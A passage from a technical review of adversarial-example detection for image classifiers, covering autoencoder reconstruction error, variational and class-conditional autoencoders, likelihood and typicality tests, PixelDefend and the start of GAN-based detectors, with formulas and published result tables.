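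Measurements on a later detector are similar. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports an average squared error of 0.00051 per value for its CIFAR-10 autoencoder, which corresponds to an L2 error of about 1.25. The paper's Carlini-Wagner perturbations had L2 norms between 0.16 and 0.18, which would raise the L2 error by about 1% under the same assumptions. PGD with a budget of 0.1 produced perturbations with a norm of 3.8, which would more than triple the error. Raw error separated clean images from these PGD images but not from the Carlini-Wagner images.

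The noise floor doesn't explain all of the misses. An FGSM perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.7, larger than the error in the worked example, and should be visible if the autoencoder erases it. Autoencoders also copy perturbations, though. If $J$ describes how the copy responds to small changes in the input, then

$$(x+\delta)-A(x+\delta)\;\approx\;\big(x-A(x)\big)+(\delta-J\delta).$$

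If an autoencoder erases the perturbation, $J\delta=0$ and all of $\delta$ enters the error, whereas if it copies the perturbation, $J\delta=\delta$ and the error does not change. The autoencoders that Aldahdooh and colleagues tested probably copied most of the FGSM noise until it became too strong for them to reproduce. The under-4% figure assumes complete erasure, so it is a generous estimate.

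A perturbation confined to one area is easier to find if the detector scores each area separately. *AutoDetect* (2025) does this for adversarial patches, conspicuous patterns that an attacker places in part of an image. It trains an autoencoder on clean images and divides each error map into equal slices. It then fits a normal distribution to the slice errors of held-out clean images and scores a new image by its worst slice. With 64 slices, a patch that makes one slice's error ten times larger raises the image's average error by only 14%, but it multiplies the worst-slice score by up to ten.

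Checking 64 slices separately raises the risk of false alarms, because any one of them can cause a clean image to be flagged. If the threshold is the 99th percentile for individual clean slices and the slices vary independently, 47% of clean images will have at least one slice above it. The threshold therefore has to be far stricter than it would be for a single slice.

### Why comparing the classifier's answers works better

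The divergence test measures only changes that affect the classifier's output. For example, a linear classifier's output may depend on only one direction in the space of 3,072 input values. An efficient attacker puts the whole perturbation along that direction, so a perturbation of length 0.30 moves the input 0.30 along it. A reconstruction error of length 1.11 in a random direction moves the copy only about $1.11/\sqrt{3072}=0.02$ along it. The reconstruction error is almost four times as large as the perturbation, but the perturbation changes the classifier's output about fifteen times as much.

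If the autoencoder removes the perturbation from an adversarial image, the classifier's output changes considerably between the image and its reconstruction, while for a clean image it should hardly change. However, autoencoders tend to blur edges and textures that classifiers use, so their reconstruction errors are not random. MagNet's extra mistakes on clean CIFAR-10 images are a sign of this, and they also limit how low the divergence threshold can be set.

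The test can therefore work even if an adversarial image stays on the manifold of natural images. It requires access to the model's output probabilities but not to its inner layers.

A strong attack can defeat the divergence test if its effect on the classifier survives reconstruction. Liu and colleagues plotted reconstruction error and divergence for CIFAR-10 images. PGD images with a budget of 0.1 had errors far outside the clean range but small divergences, because the classifier gave almost the same wrong answer before and after reconstruction. Carlini-Wagner images had normal errors and large divergences. Liu and colleagues combined the two scores in one detector, which learned the normal range of the pair from 400 clean images. It caught every PGD image and between 79% and 85% of the Carlini-Wagner images.

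The detector had a false-alarm rate of 10%, which makes it hard to use where attacks are rare. On ImageNet, where the autoencoder was trained on 1,000 photographs, the published precision figures imply that the detector flagged about 14 of the 50 clean test images.

In place of an autoencoder, Xu, Evans and Qi used ready-made filters, such as reducing the number of colour levels or setting each pixel to the median of its neighbours. Their detector flags an input when any of these filters changes the classifier's probabilities too much. The detector needs no training, and a few hundred clean images are enough to set its threshold, though with a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

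At false-alarm rates matched to MagNet's, this method caught 79% of successful attacks on MNIST, compared with MagNet's 96%. On CIFAR-10 it caught 62%, compared with MagNet's 50%, even though MagNet had trained on 45,000 clean photographs and this method uses no learned model of them. It caught only 21% of successful FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10, even at the looser threshold. Xu, Evans and Qi suspect that FGSM's perturbations are large enough to survive the filters.

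Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, went further and trained the autoencoder for the divergence test itself. They argue that an autoencoder trained to copy pixels will copy the perturbation as well. Theirs minimises

$$D\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(A(x))\big)$$

over clean images, with the classifier's weights frozen, so the copy has to get the same answer from the classifier but need not resemble the input. (To a person the copies look like noise.) With an unaware Carlini-Wagner attacker on CIFAR-10, a strong classifier was right on 80.5% of the copies. With an otherwise identical autoencoder trained on pixel error, it was right on 16.5%. As a detector the new version reached an AUROC of 0.93.

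The comparison is weaker evidence against pixel training than it looks. Accuracy with the pixel-trained autoencoder was between 16% and 17% for all five attack settings, regardless of strength, which suggests that the classifier could not recognize the reconstructed images whether or not they had been attacked. Both autoencoders had to compress each photograph into 40 numbers. On MNIST, where 10 numbers can describe a digit fairly well, accuracy was 98.9% with the pixel-trained autoencoder and 99.3% with the one trained on the classifier's output. Training on the classifier's output seems to help most when the code is too small to reconstruct the image well. It also ties the detector to one classifier, whereas MagNet's autoencoder works with any classifier of the same images.

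### Attacks that change few pixels

MagNet has a weakness that does not depend on the attacker knowing about it. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used an attack called EAD (elastic-net attack), which solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,f(x+\delta)+\|\delta\|_2^2+\beta\|\delta\|_1 .$$

Here $f$ is smallest when the classifier scores a wrong class highest by the margin that the attacker wants, and $c$ sets the weight of $f$ relative to the size of the change. With $\beta=0$ this is the ordinary L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. A positive $\beta$ adds an L1 penalty, and at each step the algorithm restores any pixel whose change is smaller than $\beta$ to its original value. This concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that most affect the classifier's output.

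Lu and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified test images from each dataset and attacked the classifier without MagNet. They then passed the resulting images to MagNet and counted an attack as successful if MagNet neither flagged the image nor repaired it. At the best settings, 90% of the L1-based examples succeeded on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

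The 52% is also hard to reconcile with Meng and Chen's report that MagNet stopped more than 80% of Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 at every strength they tried. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet, with help from Meng, and could not reproduce the original figures. Because these copies perform so differently, MagNet's published results are best treated as the top of a range.

The strength of the attack matters as much as its norm. Both attacks have a confidence setting, which fixes how much higher the wrong class must score than the right one. Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018) published MagNet's results at each confidence level in *On the Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*. The table shows the share of attacks that MagNet stopped, again with an attacker unaware of the defence.

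| Confidence | MNIST: Carlini-Wagner | MNIST: L1-based | CIFAR-10: Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10: L1-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 78.8% | 80.1% | 70.5% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 19.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 47.8% | 72.3% | 48.4% |
| 80 | not tested | not tested | 97.3% | 90.6% |

MagNet performs worst against adversarial examples of intermediate confidence. A low-confidence example barely crosses into the wrong class, and reconstruction usually pushes it back. A high-confidence example needs a perturbation large enough to raise the reconstruction error. An intermediate example is far enough into the wrong class to stay there after reconstruction, but its perturbation is still too small to detect. Meng and Chen saw a smaller drop in performance at intermediate confidence in their own CIFAR-10 results. An attacker unaware of MagNet could produce such examples just by raising the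 confidence a little to help them transfer between models.

The L1-based adversarial examples succeeded even though MagNet already used an error detector with the L1 norm on both datasets. The noise floor applies to this norm as well. If the average absolute error is 0.02 per value, the L1 error of a clean CIFAR-10 image is about 61. The most successful L1-based examples on that dataset had an average L1 norm of 2.9, so even if the autoencoder removed the perturbation completely, the score would rise by no more than 5%.

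Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen MagNet. Adding two divergence tests to the MNIST version cut the best success rate of the L1-based attack from 90% to 56%, but raised the classifier's error rate on clean digits from 0.9% to 2.3%. The autoencoders remained vulnerable when trained on L1 error instead of squared error. Hsu and colleagues added a score that estimates how much information the classifier's answers on the input and the copy share. This raised the share of attacks stopped by up to 32 percentage points on MNIST, but by at most 4 points on CIFAR-10.

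The divergence-trained autoencoder of Vacanti and Van Looveren did better against a different L1-based attack, SLIDE, with an AUROC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.93 for Carlini-Wagner. Autoencoders can therefore detect at least some L1-based attacks, but this result does not show how well the same detector would do against EAD at medium confidence.

### Bottleneck size and denoising training

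A linear autoencoder that compresses 3072 input values to a latent code of $d$ numbers keeps, on average, a share $d/3072$ of the squared length of a perturbation in a random direction. For $d=40$ that is about 1%, and the other 99% enters the reconstruction error. But a short code also discards real detail from clean images, which raises the baseline error against which a perturbation must be detected.

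The bottleneck blurs photographs more than digits. In *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019) describe how this blurring significantly lowers accuracy on clean images from harder datasets. They add direct connections from the encoder's layers to the matching layers of the decoder, so that fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. Their autoencoder repairs images and is trained on adversarial ones, so it learns to keep perturbations out of these connections. In a detector trained only on clean images, perturbations would pass through the same connections easily.

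MagNet's CIFAR-10 autoencoder has no bottleneck in the usual sense. Its inner layers keep the full resolution of the image with three values per pixel, so they hold as many numbers as the image itself. Meng and Chen relied on denoising training instead. They added random noise $\eta_i$, with a standard deviation of 0.025 per value, to each clean training image and trained the network to recover the original:

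$$\min_A\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-A(x_i+\eta_i)\|_2^2 .$$

Denoising training discourages plain copying, because a network that copied its input would copy the noise too. *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the aim as learning to return a corrupted image, which probably lies off the manifold, to its uncorrupted form. Denoising makes $J\delta$ smaller for faint, unstructured changes. This helps the reformer and the divergence test, since both depend on the reconstruction losing the perturbation.

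Noise at this level has an L2 norm of about 1.4, more than four times that of the perturbation in the worked example. A network that removes this noise may still keep part of an attacker's smaller perturbation, because random noise spreads over all directions while the perturbation follows a pattern that the classifier responds to. The alternative is to train on real perturbations, as *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (2018) did on MNIST, using FGSM examples with a budget of 0.25. This requires attack data, which training on random noise does not.

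Enlarging an autoencoder can strengthen a defence against one attack and weaken it against another. Lu and colleagues replaced the three filters in each inner layer of MagNet's autoencoders with 256. On CIFAR-10, this version stopped more Carlini-Wagner attacks at every confidence level, but the best success rate of the L1-based attack rose from 80% to 94%. Changing the size of an autoencoder's bottleneck can have similarly mixed effects on the detection of ordinary anomalies. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) varied the bottleneck of an autoencoder that rebuilds images from a memory of stored patterns. One setting scored 91.5 out of 100 at telling clothing from handwritten digits, much better than the recommended setting. On a test that paired house numbers with CIFAR-10 photographs, however, it scored 89.3, the lowest of all the models compared.

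## Variational autoencoders and likelihood scores

A plain autoencoder cannot distinguish normal latent codes from abnormal ones, a weakness that Bouman and Heskes exploited. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also learns which codes are probable, so a detector can check the code as well as the reconstruction. The VAE also estimates the input's likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to it.

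### The training objective

A VAE treats every image as the result of two random steps. It draws a code $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior and usually a standard normal distribution. It then draws the image from a distribution $p(x|z)$ whose parameters the decoder computes from the code. The likelihood of an image is therefore an average over all possible codes,

$$p(x)=\int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz ,$$

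which is far too expensive to compute directly. The encoder makes training feasible by narrowing the search. For each image it outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every number in the code. Together these define a distribution $q(z|x)$ over the codes that could plausibly have produced $x$. Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

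The expectation is the reconstruction term. If the decoder outputs a normal distribution with mean $\hat{x}$ and a fixed standard deviation $s$, then $\log p(x|z)$ equals $-\|x-\hat{x}\|^2/2s^2$ plus a constant, so this term rewards a small squared error just as an ordinary autoencoder does. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the image's codes lie from the prior. With normal distributions it is

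$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac12\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\big).$$

The KL term is zero when every $\mu_j$ is 0 and every $\sigma_j$ is 1, and the code then contains no information about the image. The term therefore penalises the encoder for every detail it stores, and it pulls the codes of normal images into one region.

The objective is also a lower bound on the log-likelihood, because

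$$\log p(x)=\mathcal{L}(x)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

and a KL divergence is never negative. The bound is tight when the encoder's distribution matches $p(z|x)$, the true distribution of codes given the image.

### Three scores from one model

**Reconstruction probability** is the reconstruction term used as a score. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, draw several codes for an input, decode each one, and average the probability of the original input under the decoded distributions. Their decoder outputs a mean and a variance for each pixel, so the same error lowers the probability more where the variance is small. An error of 0.1 adds 0.125 to the negative log-probability if the pixel's standard deviation is 0.2, and 12.5 if it is 0.02.

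For continuous data, An and Cho's score is a probability density, which can exceed 1 and changes with the scale of the pixels, so it needs a calibration set like any other score. They therefore overstate the case when they argue that probabilities make thresholds objective because 1% means 1% for any data.

They treated each MNIST digit in turn as the anomaly and trained on the other nine. The VAE's AUROC averaged 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a denoising autoencoder. It reached 0.92 when the anomaly was a 2 but only 0.14 when it was a 1, which is much worse than guessing. A 1 is a vertical stroke, and the VAE had learned to draw vertical strokes by training on other digits. Yamaç and colleagues had a similar problem with 1s and 9s a decade later.

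**Distance in latent space** measures how far an image's code lies from the codes of normal images, for example by $\|\mu(x)\|$ or the KL term. It takes little compute because it requires only the encoder. But training on normal images does not optimise the encoder to give abnormal images unusual codes, and attackers can fool an encoder the same way they fool a classifier.

**The bound on likelihood** is $\mathcal{L}(x)$ itself, which combines the quality of the copy with the improbability of the code.

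A detector can compute all three scores without class labels or examples of attacks. But as with a plain autoencoder, a small perturbation can still be indistinguishable from normal reconstruction error.

### Reconstructing the input as the predicted class

Class-conditional reconstruction avoids this noise floor by using the target model's mistake. The detector passes the target model's predicted class to a generative model, which reconstructs the input as a member of that class. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2021) gives the example of a cat photograph altered so that the target model labels it a dog. The generative model reconstructs the photograph as a dog, so its output matches the input poorly.

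Write $C(x)$ for the predicted class and $A_c(x)$ for the copy made under class $c$. The score is

$$r(x)=\|x-A_{C(x)}(x)\| .$$

Suppose an attack changes the prediction to a wrong class $t$, and that no image the model can produce for class $t$ comes within a distance $D$ of the clean image $x$. By the triangle inequality,

$$r(x+\delta)\;\ge\;D-\|\delta\| .$$

The error now depends mainly on how different the two classes look, and making the perturbation smaller does not help the attacker. The inequality holds for every attack, including one designed to fool the detector, but it is useful only if $D$ is well above the normal reconstruction error. The model has to reconstruct dogs accurately and be unable to reconstruct cats when given the class "dog". That is realistic for handwritten digits, but harder for varied photographs, where a flexible decoder may copy the colours and background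 whatever class it receives.

Experiments with adversarial patches show the difference. Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, tested a method that Qin and colleagues had proposed for imperceptible perturbations. The decoder receives only the part of the classifier's last layer that represents the predicted class. The classifiers were an ordinary convolutional network and a capsule network, which represents each class by a small matrix instead of a single number. The patches covered 40% of the image, the attacker did not take the detector into account, and the false-alarm rate was 5%. The table gives the share of patched images that fooled each classifier and, calculated from the published rates, the share of those that the detector caught.

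| Dataset | Capsule network: fooled | Of these, detected | Convolutional network: fooled | Of these, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 95% | 0.3% | 65% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 14.7% | 84% | 2.6% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.5% | 52% | 30.7% | 24% |

The 65% comes from only about two dozen images. Detection gets worse as the images become more varied, and it depends heavily on how the classifier represents its classes.

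### The Gaussian-mixture VAE

Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, built the class into the latent space. Their prior is a mixture of normal distributions, one for each class and each with its own fixed centre $\mu_y$. With encoder $f$, decoder $g$ and random noise $\epsilon$ of constant size, training minimises

$$\|x-g(f(x)+\epsilon)\|^2+\alpha\,\|f(x)-\mu_y\|^2 ,$$

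where $\alpha$ balances accurate copies against codes close to the right centre. The model classifies a new image by the nearest centre. It therefore replaces the target model, whereas MagNet can be added to an existing one.

The model rejects an image if its code is too far from the nearest centre or if its reconstruction error is too large. An attacker therefore has to move the code close to the wrong centre while keeping the decoder's output close to the original image. Ghosh and colleagues argue that these two aims conflict.

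The model labelled 98.0% of clean MNIST digits correctly, mislabelled 0.2% and rejected 1.8%. When Ghosh and colleagues ran FGSM against the encoder, the model accepted and mislabelled at most 3.9% of digits at any perturbation budget. It rejected every FGSM image on SVHN and on COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects, and every PGD image on all three datasets. These attacks used a software library's default settings and ignored the decoder. Ghosh and colleagues then tried an attack that took both thresholds into account, and no image succeeded, but they designed that attack themselves.

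Their results on clean house numbers are less reassuring. The model mislabelled 4.9% of the images without thresholds, and with thresholds it still mislabelled and accepted 4.6%. The thresholds caught only about 7% of the mistakes, which suggests that a wrong class does not reliably produce a poor copy. They also rejected some images that the model had labelled correctly, amounting to 2.3% of all images. Some of the remaining mistakes are probably ambiguous images that resemble the wrong digit. But an attacker who can find such images would not need to defeat the decoder.

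Fixing the size of the noise greatly improved detection of FGSM images. When the encoder learned the variance instead, as in a standard VAE, reconstructions became blurrier, so the reconstruction threshold had to be higher and far fewer FGSM images exceeded it.

The decoder can also help recover the correct label. For each rejected image, Ghosh and colleagues searched for the code whose decoded image came closest to it, then took the label of the centre nearest to that code. This gave the correct label for 97% of FGSM digits at a budget of 0.06 and 87% at 0.30. It also correctly labelled 110 of the 181 clean digits the model rejected. The search takes many steps per image, so they used it only on rejected images.

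They warned that the method might not scale to ImageNet, because VAEs were not good enough at generating such images.

### Separating attacks from ordinary noise

A camera in poor light produces noisy images that a classifier may still label correctly. A detector that flags these images as adversarial raises false alarms. Class-conditional reconstruction should avoid these false alarms because the predicted class is right.

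Kalaria and colleagues tested the idea with a conditional VAE that has a separate encoder and decoder for each class. They trained it on clean images with their correct labels. At test time, they used the encoder and decoder for the class predicted by the target model, a ResNet-18 classifier. The attacker did not take the detector into account. The table gives the AUROC against clean images. For random noise, a value near 0.5 is desirable.

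| Change to the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (budget 0.1 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| FGSM, L-infinity (0.15; 8/255) | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| FGSM, L2 (1.5; 1) | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| PGD (0.1; 8/255) | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The conditional VAE detector treated noisy images almost exactly like clean ones. In the same MNIST tests, MagNet's autoencoder scored 0.61 on random noise, so it was somewhat more likely to flag harmless images. It detected PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks about as well as the conditional VAE but did worse on DeepFool, scoring 0.86.

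The CIFAR-10 results are too weak for most uses. Kalaria and colleagues also add together the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and report the lowest total at any threshold. For PGD on CIFAR-10 this total is 0.59, of which the classifier's errors make up 0.09, so the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 0.50 at every threshold. At 1% false alarms, the detector can therefore catch at most about 51% of attacks. The same calculation gives maximum detection rates of 63% for Carlini-Wagner and 31% for the L2 version of FGSM.

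### Pixel and frequency VAEs

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, returned to VAEs without class conditioning. One VAE reconstructs the image's pixels. Others use its Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. One of these reconstructs the waves' amplitudes and another their phases, which determine where the waves line up. Gao and colleagues had found that perturbations affect more regions of an image in this representation than in its pixels.

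They then passed the original and the copy through a classifier and compared the activations instead of the pixels. A small network learned to recognise attacks from the differences. The complete detector is supervised because this network needs labelled attacks, although the VAEs were trained on normal images alone.

The tests varied the model the attacker used to create the adversarial inputs. The figures below are AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for the version that takes its activations from a separate pretrained network.

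| Model used to create the attack | Pixel VAE | Amplitude VAE |
|---|---|---|
| The target model itself | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| One other ordinary network | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Several ordinary networks | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| One adversarially trained network | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Several adversarially trained networks | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The frequency representation helps a little against attacks made on ordinary networks, but neither representation works well against attacks made on adversarially trained networks. When the activations came from the target model instead of the separate network, the AUROC in the last row fell to between 0.52 and 0.53, close to guessing. The separate network may have had an advantage in some of the other tests because it shared an architecture with one of the networks used to create the attacks.

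Gao and colleagues also measured how often the target model's answer changed after reconstruction, which indicates how well the VAE would work without the supervised network. The answer changed for 64% of adversarial images with a budget of 2/255 and for 39% with 8/255. It also changed for 20% of clean images, which would be the false-alarm rate of a detector that relied on this test alone. As with MagNet, larger perturbations were more likely to survive reconstruction.

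### What conditioning costs in labels

Conditioning on a class requires labelled clean images, which may be as scarce as labelled attacks. Kalaria and colleagues had about 5,000 training images for each CIFAR-10 class. A hospital with 400 diagnosed scans spread evenly over eight conditions would have 50 to train each condition's encoder and decoder.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a partial solution by training the model on 100 labelled images per class (1,000 in all) and using the rest of the training images without labels. The share of clean MNIST digits that the model mislabelled and accepted rose only from 0.2% to 0.5%. For house numbers, it rose from 4.6% to 13.6%, about the same as without any thresholds. The method still needed tens of thousands of unlabelled images.

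Using the target model's predictions as labels would carry its mistakes into the detector. If the model often misclassifies wolves as huskies, the husky decoder learns to reproduce wolves, so it also closely reconstructs a wolf image that an attack has altered to be classified as a husky.

### Why house numbers can score as more likely than the training data

Likelihood seems well suited to detection when labelled data is scarce, since it requires neither class labels nor a target model. A detector can use a model trained to estimate the density of clean images and flag any image with a low density. VAEs give only a bound on the density, but two other kinds of model compute it exactly. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from those before it and multiplies the probabilities. A flow model, such as Glow, converts the image into a code by reversible steps and accounts for how much each step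 stretches or shrinks the space.

Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension,

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on one dataset and tested it on another. The last column gives the result for a Glow model trained on the unfamiliar data.

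| Training data | Bits on new images of the same kind | Unfamiliar data | Bits on unfamiliar data | Bits if trained on that data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | House numbers | 2.39 | 2.06 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.96 | MNIST digits | 1.83 | 1.26 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values. A detector that flags low likelihoods would miss nearly all the house numbers.

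PixelCNNs and VAEs failed in the same way. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and stopping training early would not have helped either. The failure occurred in only one direction, as a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the problem to variance. Suppose two datasets have the same average image $x_0$. A second-order approximation of the difference in their average log-likelihoods is

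$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{new}}-\Sigma_{\text{train}})\big\},$$

where each $\Sigma$ is the covariance of a dataset's pixel values. For the simplified flows they analysed, the curvature term is negative, so data with less variance than the training data get a higher likelihood. House numbers have nearly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 and less variance in all three colour channels. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood. Images of a single uniform colour scored highest of all, at 0.59 bits.

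Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general explanation. If images come from a distribution $Q$, their average log-likelihood under a model $P_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-H(Q).$$

A detector needs the divergence, which measures how badly the model fits the new images. The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied and unpredictable those images are, and it does not depend on the model. If the images are simple enough, their low entropy outweighs the high divergence. This can happen even with a perfect model of the training data.

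The Glow results allow a rough estimate of the two parts. A model trained on house numbers uses 2.06 bits per value to encode them, so their entropy cannot be higher than that. At least 0.33 of the CIFAR-10 model's 2.39 bits per value must therefore come from its bad fit, which amounts to at least 1,000 bits per image. The total is still low because house numbers are simple images.

Subtracting the log-likelihood under a second, more general model cancels the entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem list several such reference models, including one trained on 80 million unrelated images and the PNG compression format. PNG is attractive when data are scarce because it needs no training. However, such ratios may not help against adversarial inputs. A perturbation that looks like noise also makes an image harder to compress, so subtracting the compressed size could remove part of the evidence.

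### Typical points are not the densest

High density is also a poor guide to what a model will generate. For example, if the centre of a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions represents a uniformly grey image, that image has the highest density, because the log-density at $x$ is a constant minus $\|x\|^2/2$.

The squared length $\|x\|^2$ of a random sample is the sum of 3,072 squared standard normal variables. It has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times 3072}\approx 78$, so nearly every sample lies about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$ from the centre. The density at the centre is $e^{1536}$ times the density at that distance, but the chance of drawing a sample within 50 of the centre is less than one in a trillion.

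Samples rarely fall near the centre, where the density is highest, because that region has so little volume. At half the usual distance the density is higher by a factor of $e^{1152}$, but a thin shell there has only about $2^{-3071}$, or $e^{-2129}$, times the volume. Samples therefore concentrate in a shell known as the typical set, and a grey image is anomalous because its density is too high.

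Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test that flags likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. For a batch of $M$ images, it computes

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right| ,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training images. The test flags the batch if $\hat\epsilon$ exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it repeatedly draws batches of the same size from held-out clean images and takes the 99th percentile of the results. The table shows the share of anomalous batches flagged. On normal images, the corresponding share was between 1% and 5%.

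| Model and training data | Anomalous data | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | Letters (NotMNIST) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 photographs | 2% | 20% | 74% |

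Larger batches help because averaging reduces the effect of random variation between images. But every image in these batches was anomalous, whereas an attacker may send one adversarial image among thousands of clean ones, which would barely change a batch average. To detect attacks, the test therefore has to work on single images, where it is weakest.

An image can also match the average likelihood without being normal. In the Gaussian example, a point with one value of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else has exactly the density of a typical sample but looks nothing like one. On real data, the PixelCNN gave letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, so the test could not separate them at any batch size. Glow had the same problem when trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the test accounts for the entropy of the training data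 but not of the incoming images.

Scarce data would cause further trouble. The test was designed for models trained on more than 25,000 examples.

### Why adversarial images can still score as unlikely

A year before the results on house numbers, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) had found likelihood much more promising in *PixelDefend*. They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked a ResNet classifier with FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, changing no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. Every attack lowered the images' likelihoods under the PixelCNN, which had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

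Their detector ranks a new image against the $N$ training images. If $T$ of those have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, its p-value is

$$p=\frac{T+1}{N+1},$$

and a low value means that the image is unusually improbable. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, so flagging values below 0.01 would give a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The method worked best on FGSM and its iterative version, whose perturbations are larger. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images also differed from clean ones, but less clearly.

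Both findings make sense if likelihood mostly reflects how predictable each pixel is from its neighbours. Images of house numbers have large smooth areas, which are easy to predict, so their likelihood is high. A perturbation adds fine irregularities, which are hard to predict, so the likelihood falls. A detector that flags low likelihoods can therefore catch a slightly altered photograph but miss a picture of something absent from its training data.

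For random noise the effect is unavoidable. Suppose someone adds an independent whole number between −8 and 8 to every pixel value, with all 17 outcomes equally likely. Ignoring values cut off at black or white, no model can encode the noisy image in fewer than

$$\log_2 17\approx 4.09$$

bits per value on average, because the noise alone contains that much information. Glow needed 3.46 bits for clean CIFAR-10 images, so noise of this size must raise its average by at least 0.6 bits per value. If the noise ranges only from −1 to 1, the minimum is 1.58 bits, which is no guarantee of any rise. An adversarial perturbation is not random, so the calculation does not strictly apply to it. But to a model that knows nothing of the classifier it probably looks much like noise, and the weaker results on smaller perturbations fit this picture.

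Song and colleagues found that random noise also lowered the likelihood, even though it hardly affected the classifier's accuracy. Their detector would therefore flag a grainy but harmless photograph, which the conditional VAE of Kalaria and colleagues is designed to accept. However, Song and colleagues' detector requires no class labels.

Song and colleagues also used the PixelCNN to repair images. PixelDefend goes through the image one value at a time and replaces each with the most probable value within a small allowed range. With an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, they reported 46% accuracy under attack. They had considered attacking the repair step and the classifier together impractical, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that did so and cut accuracy to 9% at the same budget.

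## GAN-based detectors and the diffusion models that followed

PixelDefend repairs an image one pixel value at a time. A generative adversarial network (GAN) can more directly replace the input with the most similar image that a generator of clean images can make. If the generator cannot make a similar image, the input is suspicious.

A GAN consists of two networks that train together. The generator $G$ turns a random latent code $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Training solves

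$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big].$$

Training updates the discriminator to raise the GAN objective by separating real images from generated ones, and updates the generator to lower it by making the two harder to separate. GANs produced much sharper images than the VAEs of the time because this objective doesn't reward blurry averages the way squared error does.

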